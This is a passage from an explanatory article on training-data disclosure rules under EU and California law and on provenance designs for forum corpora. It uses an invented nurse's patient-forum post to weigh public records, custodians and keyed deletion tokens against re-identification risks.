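|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or dataset card | One dataset | Its creators | Whether they collected from her forum, if they mention it |
| Croissant file | A dataset's files and columns | Its creators or the hosting site | Whether the dataset has a username column |
| License audit | Many datasets | Outside researchers | What the compiler allows others to do |
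| Business standard | A dataset that changes hands | The supplier | Usually nothing, since the record stays between companies |
| EU summary | All training data for a model | The model's developer | Whether her forum was among the largest sources |
| California summary | All training data for a system | The system's developer | The general kinds of source |

None of these would tell her whether a model's developer used her post. Shen and colleagues conclude that people can find this out only if they can query the training data itself, and that no current policy requires developers to let them.

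### How completely developers fill them in

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from other developers, plus a similar Microsoft document without the official title. They scored all five on up to 242 points, weighting important ones more heavily. "Transparency" covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the answers are, and "usefulness" covers how easily people can find and understand them.

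| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The other scores are encouraging, but the evaluators graded the documents, not the underlying data. Bria AI had an easier task because its model used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about licensed data.

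Larger developers began to file later in the year. Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The models included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template. Maynard mostly attributes this to a grace period that gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027, but that wouldn't obviously excuse a newer flagship such as Anthropic's Fable 5.

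The filed summaries show some real differences, such as OpenAI and Meta reporting that they train on users' data while the open European models do not. Other answers give little information. SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a laptop, is in the same top band for training data size as Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody keeps a central list of the summaries, and no outsider checks them, although the AI Office can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

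Compliance in California has been weaker. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized. Shen and colleagues compared three filings and found Anthropic's the most detailed. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that some datasets contain personal information. None of the three was specific enough to protect personal data.

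Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that longer lists wouldn't solve the problem, because they show what a developer collected but not why. For instance, outsiders don't know how the big laboratories decide which pages their crawlers fetch. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised decisions as a plan, so readers can't see where the developer might have chosen differently. For the nurse, the important decision was whether to include patient forums, and neither law requires the developer to explain it.

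### Whether disclosure invites lawsuits

A developer that names its sources gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Shen and colleagues think companies may rationally prefer to break a disclosure law if complying could expose them to larger copyright or privacy claims. In California the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and the disclosure law assigns no agency to enforce it. Private plaintiffs must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money.

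The incentive also works against open projects. Much of what outsiders know about personal data in scraped training sets comes from audits of collections that anyone can download, such as CommonPool, while a company that publishes nothing avoids such audits.

xAI has gone further and challenged California's law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge refused in March to block the law while the case continues. xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The legal research institute LawAI warns that xAI's argument about speech could also threaten disclosure rules in finance and other fields.

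Blankvoort and colleagues argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that small teams have already written good summaries, so wealthy laboratories can too. This answers complaints about cost, but not the fear of being sued, which is greater for a company with billions of dollars to lose.

Keeping training data secret may only postpone disclosure. Shen and colleagues mention a case in which a US court let authors inspect OpenAI's training data. Good records can also help a defendant. A developer that saved a forum's robots.txt file on the day it collected the data can show that it obeyed the file, rather than just claim that it did.

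Lawmakers could also increase the penalties for failing to disclose. Shen and colleagues recommend a designated agency with enough staff, and penalties proportional to the violation. But heavy penalties can lead to uninformative disclosures. After the United States required food companies to label sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they risked little by overreporting. AI developers could similarly protect themselves by declaring that every dataset "may include" personal information, which wouldn't help people learn which datasets actually do.

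How workable a law is also depends on how much detail it demands. A California bill, AB 412, would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that this is practically impossible, because no machine-readable list of registered works exists, and that the bill would entrench the largest companies. This is a strong objection to making developers research who owns every post, but a weak one to making them keep the address and date of each page, which their software had when it fetched the page.

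Developers could give the details to an auditor in confidence and publish only a summary. This would reduce the risk of lawsuits, though a court could still order them to hand over the records. With personal data, it would also help keep a detailed record from exposing the people it is supposed to protect.

### Why proof of origin leads back to the author

The EDPB's scraping guidelines encourage a searchable list of page addresses. Such a list is harmless for a newspaper's website, but for a forum, each address leads to the thread and the username, so publishing the list undoes the pseudonymization that the same guidelines recommend.

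Suppose the nurse's forum receives 300 posts a day. The table shows how much each detail would prove about her post and how someone could use it to trace the post to marshlight.

| Detail in the record | What it proves | How it leads back |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the thread | The exact page | One click shows her username |
| Post number | The exact post | Anyone can look it up on the forum or, after deletion, in an archive |
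| Time to the second | When she posted | Almost certainly no other post has the same time |
| Plain hash of the text | That nobody has changed the wording | Anyone with an archive can hash every post and find the match |
| Forum and month | That the post comes from a known period | It leaves about 9,000 candidates |

Rounding the time to the minute hardly hides the nurse's post. If posts arrive at random, hers would be the only one in its minute about four times in five, and more often at night, when night nurses on break are likely to write. Rounding to the day leaves about 300 candidates, but a reader who also knows that the post is about dialysis could still find it in a few minutes.

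If the corpus keeps the nurse's exact words, people may still find the thread by searching for them. Hiding the link then only slows identification, though this gives some protection against someone who wants to unmask the whole forum at once. Hiding the link protects her much better if the compiler has also rewritten the post.

Tools that help people find their own data have the same drawback. The developers of LAION-5B offered a text search so that people could find their images and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that anyone could use it to gather personal information about others. A search tool for a forum corpus would help the ward manager find the nurse's posts as much as it would help the nurse.

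### Three designs

Suppose a university team has collected the nurse's forum and wants to share the corpus. The simplest design is a public record for the dataset only:

1. During collection, the team notes the forum's name, the dates, and the terms of service and robots.txt then in force.
2. It removes links, post numbers and exact times from the posts.
3. It publishes the record with the corpus and a checksum, a fingerprint of the whole file that lets people confirm which version they have.
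4. Anyone who changes the corpus adds the changes to the record and computes a new checksum.

Alternatively, the team can keep a private record for every post with a custodian, such as a university archive that has no interest in using the data itself:

1. The team gives each post a random record number.
2. In a separate table, it enters the number beside the post's link, username and exact times.
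3. The custodian takes the table, and the team deletes its own copy.
4. The public corpus contains the text and the record numbers.
5. When the nurse proves that she was marshlight, the custodian looks up her record numbers and sends them to everyone registered as holding a copy.

Software for much of this already exists. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a program that links each training record to its sources and their authors. If an author withdraws, the program lists the affected records, even after the developer has broken the text into tokens and packed it for training. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting by record removed about 1.3 times as much as necessary, while deleting by dataset would have removed up to 101 times as much as necessary. Recording provenance slowed one common data-processing library by 1.3 to 4.0% and another by 2.1 to 19.0%.

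The program records only the authorship information that the source supplies. It also stores names and email addresses in a folder beside the project's data. That may be acceptable for Wikipedia, where edit histories are public, but a team using data from a patient forum would have to transfer the folder to the custodian before sharing anything.

With tokens (in this design, codes attached to posts, not word fragments), the team can pass on deletions without a table of links:

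1. An independent matching service computes a token from each post's number with a secret key, as in keyed hashing.
2. The team puts the tokens in the corpus and deletes the post numbers.
3. The forum sends the service the numbers of posts that members delete.
4. The service computes the tokens for those posts and sends them out in weekly batches.
5. Everyone with a copy of the corpus deletes the matching rows.

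If the nurse's post is number 88213, its token might be 7QF2. Holders see 7QF2 in a list of several hundred tokens and delete the matching row without learning the post number. They must never get the key, because with it they could compute a token for every post in a public archive and recover all the links. The service also has to refuse queries about single posts. Otherwise someone could submit 88213, get 7QF2 back and connect that corpus row to marshlight's thread.

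The closest precedent comes from services that help people remove intimate images from the internet. A person submits a fingerprint of an image, and platforms look for matches. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows that attackers can partly reconstruct images from the usual fingerprints, and concludes that these fingerprints are almost as sensitive as the images themselves. It proposes private set intersection, which *PrivacyGo* (2025) defines as a method for two parties to find the items they have in common without revealing the others.

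For forum posts, the service would compare its deletion list with a holder's post numbers, and the holder would learn only which of its own posts to delete, not which other posts had been deleted. The holder would have to keep its post numbers. The service would also have to know who its users are, because anyone who submitted every post number on the forum would learn about every deletion.

Tokens could also let people refuse before their data is collected. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list where people give details that identify them on a particular site. If the service turned usernames into tokens, a scraper could use it to check new posts against the list without receiving a file of everyone who had objected.

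The custodian and token designs also need the public dataset record, so each row below shows what people learn from the whole arrangement.

| Design | An auditor | The nurse | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset record | The forum, dates and terms, but not the origin of any one post | That the team collected from her forum while her post was up | Which forum to search |
| Private records with a custodian | The origin of any post, if the custodian grants access | Whether the corpus contains her posts, once she proves that they are hers | Nothing more from the public files, but every link and username if the custodian leaks |
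| Tokens | Whether a holder has deleted the rows on each list | That the service sent out her deletion, but not necessarily who had the post | Which rows people wanted removed, and every link if the key leaks |

### A sample record for the nurse's forum

The record below combines a public part with the custodian's entry for one post. All the details are invented.

| Field | Public record | Custodian's entry for the nurse's post |
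|---|---|---|
| Source | Public threads of a named multiple sclerosis forum, about 136,000 posts | Link to the thread, post 88213, username marshlight |
| Reason for choosing it | Study of fatigue among shift workers | The thread mentions night shifts |
| Collection route | The team's own crawler, under its own name and without logging in | Fetched at the first attempt |
| Dates | Posts from January 2020 to March 2021, collected in April 2021 | Posted 9 March 2021 at 02:14:37, collected 12 April at 16:05:10 |
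| Terms and refusal signals | The terms did not mention scraping, and robots.txt excluded only members' profiles. Copies of both attached | No objection from marshlight at the time |
| Transformations | New user codes in each thread, place names masked, exact duplicates removed | Username replaced with user_48213, one town masked |
| Holder of the key | A named university archive, with a contact address | Row 48213 of the replacement table |
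| Deletion date | Monthly check for deleted posts, whole corpus to be deleted by the end of 2031 | Deleted from the forum 3 June 2026, removed from the corpus 1 July |
| Onward recipients | Two universities and one AI developer, each named with a date | All three notified 1 July, two have confirmed |

Software can fill in much of this during collection. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for assessing scraped datasets, lists timestamps and failed requests among the details a program can log. Researchers can recover some other details from their scripts later, but they have to write down their reasons and assumptions themselves. Orr finds these missing from official disclosures, so the sample includes a field for them.

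Saving a copy of robots.txt is better than describing it, because sites change the file. With saved copies, Lee and colleagues could have determined whether CommonPool's sources banned Common Crawl's robot before or after the crawl.

Once the recipients confirm that they have deleted the post, the custodian should remove the nurse's link and username from its entry, since it no longer needs them. It might keep a token for the post so that the team doesn't add the post again from another archive.

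### Which design works where

| Test | Public dataset record | Private records with a custodian | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives copying and merging | Poorly | Fairly well | Well |
| Cost for small research groups | Low | High | Low if they can share a service |
| Outsiders can check it | Partly | Only with permission | Partly |
| Supports removal | Poorly | Well | Well for posts deleted on the platform |
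| Protects privacy | Well | Only while the custodian is secure | Well while the key is secret |

A public record is easy to lose because it is a separate file that people can leave behind when they copy the data. Record numbers and tokens stay with the posts unless someone removes those columns. Tokens work better than random record numbers when two teams merge corpora that contain the same post. The record numbers would differ, so the nurse might need two custodians to act, but a shared service gives both copies the same token. However, if one team masked her town and the other masked her job, anyone could match the tokens and restore both details.

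Storage is cheap even for a very large corpus. A 32-byte token for each of the 378 million Reddit posts and comments that Dolma's team started with would take about 12 gigabytes. The main expense is staff, because a custodian has to verify identities, answer requests and protect the table for years. A small research group can't promise that, but a university archive or dataset host could do it for many groups at once.

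Outsiders can check part of a public record against the forum's server logs or old copies of its terms. With a custodian's permission, an auditor can also compare randomly chosen posts with their recorded sources. If 300 posts all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the records are wrong. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private table on the first day. This would reveal any later changes but wouldn't prove that the original entries were true.

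A source that the team never recorded is harder to detect. Shen and colleagues suggest canaries, which are distinctive invented texts that a website can plant to see whether they turn up in a model. They also warn that editing a single comma completely changes an ordinary hash. This is one reason to compute tokens from post numbers instead of the text.

The token design handles deletions in bulk, and no author has to reveal her identity to a stranger. It doesn't help someone who can't delete her post because she has lost her password, but a custodian could handle her request individually. Neither design reaches people who downloaded a copy without registering, and neither removes anything from a trained model, though a developer could use either to find out what to leave out of the next one.

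For a patient forum, private records with a custodian seem worth keeping because the corpus is small, its posters have a lot to lose, and some will need an individual answer. The custodian should release the text only to registered users, so that removal notices reach everyone who has a copy. For a general corpus of several billion posts, tokens are more realistic because nobody could review requests on that scale by hand. A small team that can't manage either could publish the dataset record and its findings, and withhold the posts.

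Tokens also depend on platforms announcing deletions. Bluesky would be the easiest place to try them because its firehose is open. An independent service for Reddit posts would first need Reddit's cooperation.
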